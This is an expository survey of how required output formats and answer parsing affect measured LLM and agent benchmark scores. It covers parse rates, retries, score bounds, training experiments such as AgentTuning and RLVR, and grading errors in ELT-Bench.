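| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| The API's JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with the full schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but does not prescribe any fields. The 9-point loss with JSON mode could be due to chance. The full schema was significantly worse than JSON mode, even though the replies were longer, because the model had to fill in so many fields.

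In the last condition, the API required the model to submit its answer as a tool call, and GPT-4o-mini wrote only the call's arguments, with no reasoning before them. Its 10% score therefore mainly measures how well it solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning. When the tool call was optional, it made one on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. When it could reason in one turn and submit the answer in the next, it scored 59%.

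Forcing a tool call is a convenient way to prevent unreadable actions in agent evaluation, but a model that doesn't reason before or inside the call may choose worse actions. Some models can write text and a tool call in the same reply. GPT-4o did so on 70 problems when the call was optional, and it scored 57%, about the same as in free text.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

Lee and colleagues agree with Fan that models lose accuracy when they have to reason and format at the same time, and that reasoning first recovers most of the lost accuracy. They differ on which models are at risk. Lee and colleagues contrast open models with recent closed ones and suggest that developers could train open models to resist the effect. Fan expects any model to lose accuracy if the problems are hard enough for it.

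Requiring a format did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's score in Lee and colleagues' study, but lowered it by 36 points in Fan's. The test conditions explain most of this difference. Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and used a two-field schema, while Fan allowed 2,048 tokens and used a much longer schema. When Fan used a two-field schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free text.

Fan's best argument against a simple divide between open and closed models is that Claude Opus 4.7, a strong closed model, may lose accuracy on very hard problems when it must answer in JSON. On 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The difference is only seven problems and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Extended thinking narrowed the difference to three problems.

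"Spare capacity" is also hard to measure independently of the losses it is supposed to explain. Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate in free text, so accuracy alone does not predict which will lose accuracy under a format requirement. Fan points out that Haiku needed a median of 665 tokens on problems that Sonnet solved in 94. But longer solutions are also more likely to reach the token limit, which was Haiku's main problem.

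Fan's account still fits the results for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o well, and Lee and colleagues' results don't rule it out. Their closed models may have had enough capacity to handle a two-field schema. To separate the effects of training from those of difficulty, researchers would have to test open and closed models of equal free-text accuracy on the same hard problems, with the same schema and a generous token limit.

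### How much depends on the parse rate

Lee and colleagues graded answers leniently so that unreadable ones would not distort the results, but many benchmarks count unreadable answers as wrong. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured how much this matters by asking the same questions with five "wrappers", the instructions around a question that specify the form of the answer. The five forms were a bare answer, a JSON object, lines with named fields, the same lines between delimiters, and reasoning followed by a final answer.

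For a given model and task, let *A*_f be the accuracy with wrapper *f* and *P*_f the parse rate. Mehta defines three measures:

FSI = max *A*_f − min *A*_f

PSI = max *P*_f − min *P*_f

nFSI = FSI / (mean *A*_f + 10⁻⁶)

The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the wrappers, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same difference for the parse rate. The third measure divides the FSI by the average accuracy, because a 10-point difference matters more for a model that scores 20% than for one that scores 90%. A tiny constant added to the average accuracy prevents division by zero.

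Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times with each wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies. Mehta padded the prompts with spaces to make their lengths similar.

| Model | FSI | PSI | nFSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 2.370 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.926 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 | 0.601 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

On average, Phi-4 scored 76 points higher on a task with its best wrapper than with its worst. With the JSON wrapper, it began 85.3% of its replies with a Markdown code fence, although the instructions ruled out Markdown. The script could read only 2.8% of its JSON replies, and its accuracy was 0.7%. About 25% of the readable replies were therefore correct, but there were too few to show much about what Phi-4 knew.

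Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy and parse rate had a correlation of 0.825. Mehta also fitted a regression that allows for differences between models (*α*), tasks (*γ*) and wrappers (*δ*):

*A* = *βP* + *α* + *γ* + *δ* + *ε*

Here *ε* is the part of accuracy the other terms do not explain. The estimated *β* was 0.819, so a parse rate 10 points higher was associated with accuracy about 8 points higher.

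In this test, the wrappers changed scores mainly by changing how many answers the script could parse. Accuracy depends partly on the parse rate because of how the test is scored: if unparseable answers count as wrong, accuracy cannot exceed the parse rate. The result therefore cannot show that a format leaves a model's reasoning intact.

Mehta also limited each reply to 24 tokens, about the length of a sentence. This left almost no room for reasoning, and many replies in the fifth wrapper must have ended before the final answer. The limit probably made some models look more sensitive than they would be in ordinary use. The four models are also older, and the largest was by far the most stable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

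### Choosing tools in ordinary language

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls, where a schema can rule out wrong actions as well as prescribe a layout. Johnson and colleagues tested tool selection directly. In their method, a model reads a user's message, considers which tools are relevant and then writes the name of every available tool followed by YES or NO. A parser finds the tools marked YES and runs them. For a music venue's customer service, for example, the list includes past purchases, upcoming events and a transfer to a human.

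The study compared the YES/NO list with ordinary structured tool calling in two settings, customer service and mental health support. Each setting had 16 invented messages, and the model had to select exactly the right set of tools. Across 6,400 trials with ten models, average accuracy was 69.1% with structured calls and 87.5% with the YES/NO list. Open models gained 26.1 percentage points with the list, and closed models gained 10.6.

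The two methods differed in more than their format. The prompt for the YES/NO list told the model to think first and decide on each tool separately. Johnson and colleagues suggest that checking every tool may explain part of the gain. A fairer control would be a JSON schema with a reasoning field and a true-or-false value for each tool. Without that control, the results show that the whole method worked better, but not how much of the gain came from avoiding JSON.

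The largest gain, Kimi K2's rise from 40% to 90%, may also be partly due to the hosting service. Johnson and colleagues ran the model through Together AI rather than Moonshot's own service, and vLLM's investigation of the same model family had shown that unsuitable serving software can lose many valid calls. Johnson and colleagues do not report what caused Kimi K2's failures.

In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with their own code, 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy was 62.3% with the YES/NO list and 47.4% with structured calls, and 11 of the 14 models did better with the list. Errors, such as failed requests and unreadable replies, fell from 755 to 51.

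Two models account for 627 of the 755 errors. Mistral-7B, which has no built-in tool calling, failed in all 320 of its structured trials, and Qwen3-VL failed in 307. Somma and colleagues scored both at 0% for structured calls because the few replies that got through would have been misleading. This scoring is reasonable for judging whether the method works in practice, but it mixes the effect of unsupported features with the effect of the format. Among the other 12 models, the average gain was about 8.5 points.

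The individual results also differ sharply from the original ones.

| Model | Original, structured | Original, YES/NO list | Replication, structured | Replication, YES/NO list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80.3% | 81.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4's score with structured calls fell 66 points between the two experiments, although the model, the messages and the tools were nominally the same. Somma and colleagues think the way they connected to the model may explain the drop. Kimi K2's large gain disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with structured calls in the replication, but some of its data were missing. The replication supports the average advantage of the YES/NO list, but not the sizes of the gains for particular models.

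Both experiments tested only a single choice of tools that take no arguments. A music venue's assistant can request a list of events by answering just YES, but an agent that edits files has to give a path and the new text, so the parser again needs rules for where each part begins and ends. Neither study tested whether the advantage holds when tools take arguments or over many turns.

### Errors that spread between steps

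In a multi-step process, one badly formatted message can damage the steps that follow. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) describes a system for programming tasks in which a 7-billion-parameter model plays several roles in turn, and each role had to pass its work to the next as JSON. The model produced malformed JSON 30 to 40% of the time, but its replies in ordinary language were almost always usable.

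When the JSON was malformed, the program passed the raw text to the next role, which then received fragments of JSON mixed with reasoning and no longer had the original question. A wrong final result could therefore come from a missing bracket several steps earlier. The final answer could still be perfectly formatted, so evaluators would have to check the parse rate at each step to detect the problem.

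### Different formats for function calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard now includes a test of format sensitivity. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists it with web search and memory among the basic abilities agents need. The leaderboard reports the result separately from the overall score, so a model can rank high and still do poorly with an unfamiliar format.

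Results on other parts of the benchmark show that no format is best for every kind of task. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compared JSON calls with Python programs that call the same tools, across 14 models and 309 of the benchmark's tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with Python. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points each, and five Anthropic models gained 0 to 6.5 points.

But on tasks that required several calls at once, Python was 14.1 points worse on average. Part of the gap came from three OpenAI models' line-break errors, which did the most harm in scripts with several calls. On another group of tasks, Python was 10.0 points better. An evaluator who used only one of these groups could have recommended either format, depending on the group.

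A prompt can raise a model's score on this benchmark without making the model better at choosing functions. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) added written advice to prompts and checked where the gains came from. They rescored the answers after converting them to a standard form, and compared the advice with prompts that explained only the format. Closer agreement with the expected format explained several of the apparent gains better than improved skill did.

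### When longer instructions cause format errors

Evaluators often respond to format errors by adding instructions. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested how well added instructions work, using six models and 24 small tasks in a folder of 12 files. In some tasks the model had to change a file, and in others it had to look something up and return it as JSON. The prompt included all the files, so the tasks were closer to single questions than to the long runs of a typical agent.

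Cho used three versions of the harness's prompt. The light version contained two lines, one of which was the task. The balanced version added four stages of work (plan, execute, check and respond) and a list of files the model could change. The strict version had six stages, explicit success criteria and a description of how the program would check the result. Each model attempted each task once with each version, for 432 runs in all.

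| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with extended thinking | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed ten tasks with the balanced prompt and eight with the strict one. All 18 failures were in tasks that required JSON, and Cho's program classified them all as format violations. Gemini solved all four tasks that involved looking something up when it had the light prompt, but none of them with the strict prompt. It solved every simple file-editing task with all three prompts.

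Cho suggests that instructions to plan, check and report led Gemini to write explanations where the task called for bare JSON. If so, the problem was partly that the instructions conflicted, and a shorter prompt with the same conflict might also have failed. Cho recommends putting the required format at the end of the prompt, separate from the instructions about how to work, but did not test this.

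Qwen3.5-122B did best with the strict prompt, solving 22 tasks compared with 21 with the light prompt. Each combination had only one run, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 58.3% is about 37% to 78%. Gemini's drop from 23 solved tasks to 14 is harder to attribute to chance, but the experiment is too small to show that reasoning models in general benefit from strict prompts. Qwen3.5-2B solved 14 tasks with the balanced prompt and at most one with the others, which suggests that evaluators should try several prompts before judging a small model.

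Cho concludes that the more capable models understood the tasks and failed only because they added prose. The classification does not establish this, because it gives each failure a single label. Some of Gemini's 18 failed replies may have contained wrong answers as well as extra prose. Extracting and grading the JSON would show how many answers were correct.

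## Telling a format failure from a lack of capability

Before looking for the cause of a low score, an evaluator can calculate how much of it unreadable outputs could explain.

### From one turn to a whole run

For a single step, the score is the parse rate *q* times *c*, the share of parsed outputs that are correct. For a run of *T* independent turns that ends at the first unreadable output, it is

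score = *q*ᵀ × *s*

where *s* is the share of fully readable runs that solve the task. The table shows how many household games of 35 turns would stay readable to the end.

| Parse rate per turn | No retry | One independent retry | One retry that fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17% | 92% | 41% |
| 98% | 49% | 99% | 70% |
| 99.5% | 84% | 99.9% | 92% |

The formula also works backwards. If a model solves 30% of such games without retries, a parse rate of 98% implies that it solves about 61% of the games in which every reply is readable, while a parse rate of 99.5% implies only 36%. Rounding both parse rates to "about 99%" hides most of this difference.

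Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a model's output is always readable in half of its runs and has a parse rate of 96% in the other half, the average is still 98%, but 62% of runs survive instead of 49%. Errors can also cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones, and that hiding older turns from Gemma3 12B let it stay accurate for longer. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews this work, the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering. Counting the runs that ended with an unreadable output is therefore safer than estimating their number from the average parse rate.

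### Why a second attempt is not a fresh start

The 99% in the table rests on the assumption that a retry succeeds as often as a first attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The failed tool calls contained typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a slightly wrong tool name. After the harness added a failed call and its error message to the prompt, the probability of that call among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they produced exactly the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before it was added to the prompt.

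To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. This left 83% of the effect in place, so most of it came from the text of the failed call in the prompt. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model then received the same prompt that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

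Larger models can make the opposite mistake and fail to repeat a call when they should. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a temporary fault, when the right response was to repeat the call, five of six models in the 7-to-35-billion range did so in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then had the harness describe the failure in a new user message and advise the model what to do next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On a second benchmark it made no measurable difference. Two harnesses that allow the same number of retries can therefore produce different scores if they report failures differently.

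Gumaan also cites Yang's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, where treating three attempts as independent overstated the chance of at least one success by 17.4 points.

A harness can instead restart the whole task. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the contents of personal computers, does this after an unreadable or empty answer, a tool failure or a timeout, but never after a readable wrong answer. If a model produces a readable answer in 60% of runs, and half of these answers are correct, it would score 30% without reruns and 42% with one. With unlimited reruns, its score would approach 50%, but only if the unreadable answers occur at random. A model that can never write the answer to a particular task in the right format would still fail that task.

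### The lowest and highest possible scores

If the evaluator cannot rerun anything, the existing records still set limits. Suppose that, out of *N* runs, *S* succeeded and *F* ended because of an invalid format. Counting every format failure as a task failure gives the lowest score, and counting each one as a success gives the highest:

*S* / *N* ≤ score without format failures ≤ (*S* + *F*) / *N*

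If a model has 20 successes, 50 format failures and 30 readable failures in 100 runs, the limits on its success rate are 20%, counting every format failure as a failure, and 70%, counting every one as a success. A second model with 45 successes and 5 format failures in 100 runs has limits of 45% and 50%. The second model has the higher reported score, but the first could still be better.

In AgentBench's database task, where 53.3% of runs ended with an invalid format, the average limits are more than 53 points apart, so they are very weak evidence of what the models could have done. The limits are most useful when even the upper limit is low, because unreadable outputs then cannot explain the poor result.

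Some papers give each cause only as a percentage of failures, which an evaluator has to convert into a percentage of all runs. In *UniACE*, Zhu and colleagues attributed 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures to parsing and 31.8% to poor reasoning. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 16.9% and 52.1%. If both models solved 60% of the tasks on some benchmark and failed in these proportions, fixing every parsing failure could raise DeepSeek-V3.2's score by at most about 15 percentage points and Gemini-3-Flash's by about 7.

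The upper limit accounts only for unreadable outputs. A required format can also make readable answers worse, as it did for GPT-4o-mini in Fan's experiments, so a model might score above this limit in a different format.

### Why accuracy among parsed runs misleads

Leaving out the unreadable runs and reporting *c* alone can mislead, because parser failures are often not random but more frequent on hard tasks. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks.

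| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks with readable output | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct among these | 36 (80%) | 43 (86%) |
| Hard tasks with readable output | 15 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct among these | 3 (20%) | 13 (26%) |
| Accuracy among all readable outputs | 39 of 60 (65%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

Model B is better on both kinds of task, but model A scores 9 points higher because the calculation excludes most of A's hard tasks, where its answers were unreadable. If A were as accurate on the tasks with unreadable answers as on those with readable answers of the same difficulty, it would score 50%.

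Parse failures are often more common on harder questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a pattern-matching script failed to find an answer in models' replies to multiple-choice questions. For Apertus-70B, it failed on 0.1% of the easy science questions in ARC Easy and 21.2% of the much harder ones in GPQA. For a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the rates were 3.6% and 36.4%. Harder questions may lead to longer replies that depart from the required format or run out of space. However, for one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the failure rate was higher on ARC Easy (98.7%) than on GPQA (83.0%).

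Splitting the results by difficulty reduces the problem, but the parser may still fail on the hardest tasks within each group. The evaluator should therefore publish each group's parse rate along with its accuracy.

### Llama 2 before and after agent training

These distinctions are hard to apply to real results, as the *AgentTuning* experiments (Zeng et al., 2023) show. Llama 2 scored close to zero on many agent tasks, then improved greatly after fairly little training. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the model already had the ability before this training.

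Their agent data consisted of 1,866 runs on six kinds of task, and in nearly all of them GPT-4 fully completed the task. They mixed these runs with ordinary conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, at a ratio of one part agent data to four parts conversation, and trained the chat versions of Llama 2 on the mixture. They then tested the models on new examples of the six tasks and on six tasks that were not in the agent data.

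The overall scores are averages rescaled as in AgentBench, so a score of 1 means average performance among the tested models. GPT-4 scored 2.75 on the tasks covered in training and 2.13 on the unseen ones.

| Llama 2 model | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.19 | 1.96 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 13B | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
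| 70B | 0.27 | 2.55 | 0.51 | 1.40 |

Zeng and colleagues base their explanation mainly on how the original models failed. They used simple rules to classify the first error in each failed run on three training tasks (the household game, web shopping and the knowledge graph). Llama 2 often repeated itself or took invalid actions. In one knowledge-graph run, the 70B model responded to an error by asking the user to implement the function it was supposed to call. The trained models made far fewer such mistakes, but their general abilities had barely changed. The 70B model's overall score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Zeng and colleagues therefore speculate that training activated an existing ability instead of creating one.

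The original scores on MiniWoB++, a collection of small computer exercises, support them. The 13B version of Llama 2 solved 19.6% of the exercises and the 70B version only 0.7%. The larger model is unlikely to have understood the exercises so much less well. After training, the 70B model solved 60.7%. MiniWoB++ accounts for more than a third of that model's total gain on the unseen tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on an original score that was probably misleading.

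Other results are harder to explain as activation alone. The 7B model's success rate in the household game rose from 2% to 84%, above GPT-4's 78%. Its training data included 336 successful household runs, which show where to search and in what order to act as well as how to write a command. Zeng and colleagues trained another 7B model on unfiltered runs, including ones where GPT-4 failed. It scored 1.34 on the training tasks, compared with 1.96 for the model trained on filtered runs. If the models had learned only the format from these runs, failed runs should have been almost as useful as successful ones, although some of GPT-4's failures may have been format errors.

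### What the agent data added

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on each part of the mixture separately, and the results are the paper's best evidence of what caused the improvement.

| Model | Training data | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full mixture | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| 7B | Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 7B | Agent runs only | 1.34 | 0.09 |
| 13B | Full mixture | 2.11 | 0.78 |
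| 13B | Conversations only | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 13B | Agent runs only | 1.57 | 0.10 |
| 70B | Full mixture | 2.55 | 1.40 |
| 70B | Conversations only | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 70B | Agent runs only | 2.47 | 0.87 |

On unseen tasks, the two smaller models did about as well when trained on conversations alone as on the full mixture. Training on agent runs alone made them much worse than the original Llama 2. Only the 70B model gained clearly from adding agent runs to the conversations. Its score rose from 0.51 originally to 0.98 with conversations alone and 1.40 with both, so conversations alone produced about half of the improvement.

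Training on conversations, without any of the agent runs, also raised the 70B model's score on the training tasks from 0.27 to 0.99. This fits the view that some of the original failures were elementary. But better instruction following is also an ability, and the model could have learned it from conversations with stronger models.

For the 7B and 13B models, the results give little reason to think that agent training brought out a general ability to act as an agent. They are consistent with the models following instructions better and having learned the six training tasks. The 70B result has at least two possible explanations. Training on agent runs may have removed format errors and bad habits that hid an existing ability, or it may have taught a way of working that a larger model can apply to other tasks, such as checking the result of one action before choosing the next. Zeng and colleagues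 classified errors only on tasks covered in training, so we can't tell from their analysis which explanation is right. Parse rates on the unseen tasks, before and after training, would help distinguish them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, tried to separate format from reasoning in the training data. They first trained a model on tool-use runs in the ReAct format and measured its loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token. The loss on the format fell quickly to 0.04, while the loss on the content was still 0.54. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 96% and 58% per token, so the model had almost mastered the format while it was still uncertain about the content.

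The researchers then rewrote the runs as ordinary conversation, keeping a small amount of data in the original formats. The average score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, rose from 61.8 to 64.9. When they halved the part of the data that taught formats, the score rose to 65.9. When they instead halved the part that taught reasoning, it fell to 63.8. These differences are small, but they suggest that the model needed few examples to learn the format and gained more from examples of reasoning.

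A quarter of the *Agent-FLAN* data also produced the largest part of the gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The researchers take this as a sign that a small amount of data can elicit most of an agent's abilities. But a quarter was still roughly 6,000 examples, and we would also expect a steep early gain if the model learned the easiest new skills first.

### Reinforcement learning and the answer box

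The same question has come up since 2025 about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and receives a reward when a program judges its answer correct. The program can reward only answers it can parse, so the model learns the expected format along with anything it learns about the problems.

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) shows how much of a measured gain can come from learning the answer format. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems and required the final answer to follow four hash signs. Accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4% when a strict script checked only for an answer after the hash signs. It rose by 4.6 points under a lenient script that took the last number in the reply if it found no answer there. When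 the researchers stopped requiring the hash signs for a reward, the strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, averaged over three training runs.

Much of the gain in strict score did not require training. A single example in the prompt raised the original model's strict score from 11.1% to 55.5%, and rewording the instruction raised it to 54.4%. Chang and colleagues' figures imply that the lenient score stayed around 70% in all three cases. The example and the new wording therefore made the answers easier to find without making them correct more often.

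Two people also judged a sample of the replies. Their judgments put the real gain between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how the researchers counted unclear answers. The sample was too small to rule out no gain or a much larger one.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined models that other groups had already released. In one example, the original Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the version trained with reinforcement learning put the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a box around an answer. Both were right, but a script that read only the box missed the first. Lyu scored each pair of models with scripts copied from public code and with one new script that could read either form. The part of the gain due to format is

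format gain = gain under the public script − gain under the common script

On 500 science questions, this pair's gain was 30.6 points under the box-only script and 9.8 under the common script, so 20.8 points came from format. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points under the public scripts and 4.0 under the common script, so about 82% of the public-script gain was due to format. When language models read a sample of the replies instead, the figure was 77%.

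The result does not hold for every model. For a 32B model trained with a different recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval from about −19% to 20%. That model's original version already put its answers in a box when asked. The 82% is not an estimate of how much any published result was inflated, because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts. The 82% also depends on the script. On the same 500 questions, a public script that could read letters in ordinary text recorded a gain of 1.0 point, less than Lyu's script did.

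In self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its answer, the same confusion can arise without training. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, divide the change in accuracy into parts that add up exactly:

change = (*W* − *L*) + *R* − *U*

*W* is the share of questions where a readable answer went from wrong to right, and *L* the share where one went from right to wrong. *R* is the share where an unreadable answer became readable and right, and *U* the share where a right answer became unreadable. Only *W* − *L* compares two readable answers. In the 12 combinations of model and task with a substantial number of unreadable answers, the format terms, *R* and *U*, were generally larger. The formula could also describe a model before and after training. But it does not show whether an answer that became readable had also changed, so *R* may include some real improvement.

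A starting score can also be unfairly low for other reasons. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested. They suggest better parsing, the recommended sampling settings, a high enough token limit and few-shot prompts. They did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also have risen under better conditions, so the comparison weakens the evidence for the gains but doesn't show that there were none.

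Some researchers now control for format. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) clarified its instructions and accepted more answer formats before comparing an original model with a trained one, because the original often did not write answers in the form the grading program expected. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trained a second set of models with a reward only for correct formatting. Its full method usually did better than this control, but sometimes only matched it or did slightly worse. Format does not seem to explain the whole gain in those experiments.

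Reports on agent training rarely separate format failures from a lack of capability. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), for instance, describes a small model whose errors in single actions fell by about 20% during reinforcement learning while its task score rose from 66.0 to 71.0. The training rewarded both correct actions and completed tasks, so the five-point gain could have come from either reward.

### A diagnostic procedure

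No single test settles the matter, but an evaluator can combine five, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | Result that points to format | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcripts | The content is right but the parser rejects it | The plan is already wrong before any format error |
| Score the same outputs leniently | The score rises sharply | The readable answers are wrong too |
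| Change the format | The same model does much better in another format | The score is similarly low in several familiar formats |
| Add a demonstration with no task content | The parse rate and the score both rise | The parse rate rises but the score does not |
| Train briefly on the format alone | The score rises although the data contain no help with the task | The outputs become readable but remain wrong |

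Reading transcripts is the first step because an automatic label can miss the cause of a failure. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an experimental model for Indian languages whose score on one group of function-calling tasks fell from 80.0 to 0.5 after reinforcement learning. These tasks required two or more calls in the same message, but the model usually made one call and waited. The parser could read the model's calls, so the parse rate would not have revealed the problem. In 95 of 96 cases the researchers examined, the model made the missing call on its next turn. It had trained in an environment that returned a result after every call, and had apparently learned to wait for one.

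A language model can help read the transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses one to grade each task from 0 to 3 for problems with its answer format. The highest grade covers cases where the format caused a failure despite correct reasoning. The grader must work through the task itself and cite the relevant messages, which makes its decision easier for a person to check.

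Lenient scoring works well for final answers, but in an agent's run it can recover only the first unreadable action, since nobody knows what would have followed. If the harness can restore the environment to that point, the evaluator can correct the action's layout without changing the command and let the model continue. When a reply contains reasoning but no clear answer, the evaluator can ask the model to state one under constrained decoding. *The Calibration Floor* did this with reasoning its models had already written. Doing so removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change in accuracy and the part based on readable answers, across 14 model-task combinations. Asking for the answer again can also change it, which may explain some of the remaining 29%.

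A lenient script can also give too much credit. In one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, 67 of 500 replies contained the right answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. One model worked out −50 but reported 50. Whether that counts as a format failure depends on which answer a user would have acted on, so it is best to count such cases separately.

An evaluator testing other formats should include one that the model probably knows from training. Qin and colleagues' base models, for example, did far better with a mixture of Markdown and XML than with JSON. Training can also make a familiar format harder for a model to use. Qwen2.5-7B originally put its answer after hash signs in 95% of replies when asked to do so. After reinforcement learning with boxed answers, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs, although almost all the replies without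 hash signs still contained a boxed answer.

A demonstration with no task content is difficult to write, because even a simple run shows some way of working. For an agent that repairs code, the demonstration could show another agent using the same labels and tool calls to read a short text file and report its first word. Comparing the demonstration with a clearer instruction is also useful, because rewording the prompt helped Qwen2.5-1.5B almost as much as an example did.

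For the training test, the data should use the required format on trivial or unrelated tasks, because successful runs on the benchmark, like those in *AgentTuning*, teach the format and the task together. A control copy of the model should be trained on the same content in another format, since training can itself lower accuracy. Chang and colleagues trained two copies of a model on 7,377 solutions that were identical except for the marker before the final answer. The copy trained with hash signs switched firmly to that format, and the other kept using the box. Lenient accuracy fell from about 70% to 55% in both. An evaluator who had trained only the hash-sign copy could have blamed the new format for the loss, or concluded that the model had never been able to solve the problems.

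## When correct work is rejected because of its format

An agent can write every action correctly and finish the task but still get no credit. Many benchmarks grade only the final result, such as a number, a file or a table, using a script that compares it to a stored answer. If the script requires an exact match instead of an equivalent answer, it will mark some correct work as a failure.

Suppose an agent has to summarize a shop's deliveries in a table. Its table could be correct and still differ from the stored answer in any of these ways.

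| Difference | Agent's table | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.5 (in km) | 1500 (in m) |
| Date style | 3 April 2026 | 2026-04-03 |
| Rounding | 0.67 | 0.6667 |
| Column type | true | 1 |
| Row order | Leeds, York | York, Leeds |

A person would accept all of these unless the task asked for the stored form. Correct work is rejected more often when a script accepts a table only if every column matches. If the script wrongly rejects 5% of correct columns, independently of each other, a correct table with 12 columns passes with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%.

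Unlike an unreadable action in the middle of a run, this kind of fault leaves a finished result that evaluators can grade again.

### An audit of 660 rejected columns

ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build extract, load and transform (ELT) data pipelines. The agent collects data from databases, files and online services, loads it into a central warehouse, and writes SQL that turns it into tables for analysis. The benchmark has 100 tasks with 203 target tables, which average about 12 columns each. A table counts as correct only if its columns match the stored reference columns.

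In the original test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 1% of the tables right. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (March 2026), Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues ran the same harness with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agent got 46 tables right, or 22.66%. In 81 tasks, the agent produced its tables but the script rejected at least one column, for a total of 660 rejected columns.

To find out why columns were rejected, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the task description, the source data, the agent's SQL and both versions of each table. For every rejected column, the model had to write SQL that reproduced the stored answer exactly, which would show where the agent's version had diverged. It succeeded for 630 columns. A data engineer then read all the reports and assigned each column to one cause.

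| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
| The script rejected an equivalent result | 156 | 23.6% |
| The column's description was ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| The stored answer was wrong | 30 | 4.5% |

The benchmark was therefore at fault for 218 columns, or 33.0%. At least one of these columns appeared in 67 of the 81 failed tasks, and in 12 of those 67 the agent had made no mistakes.

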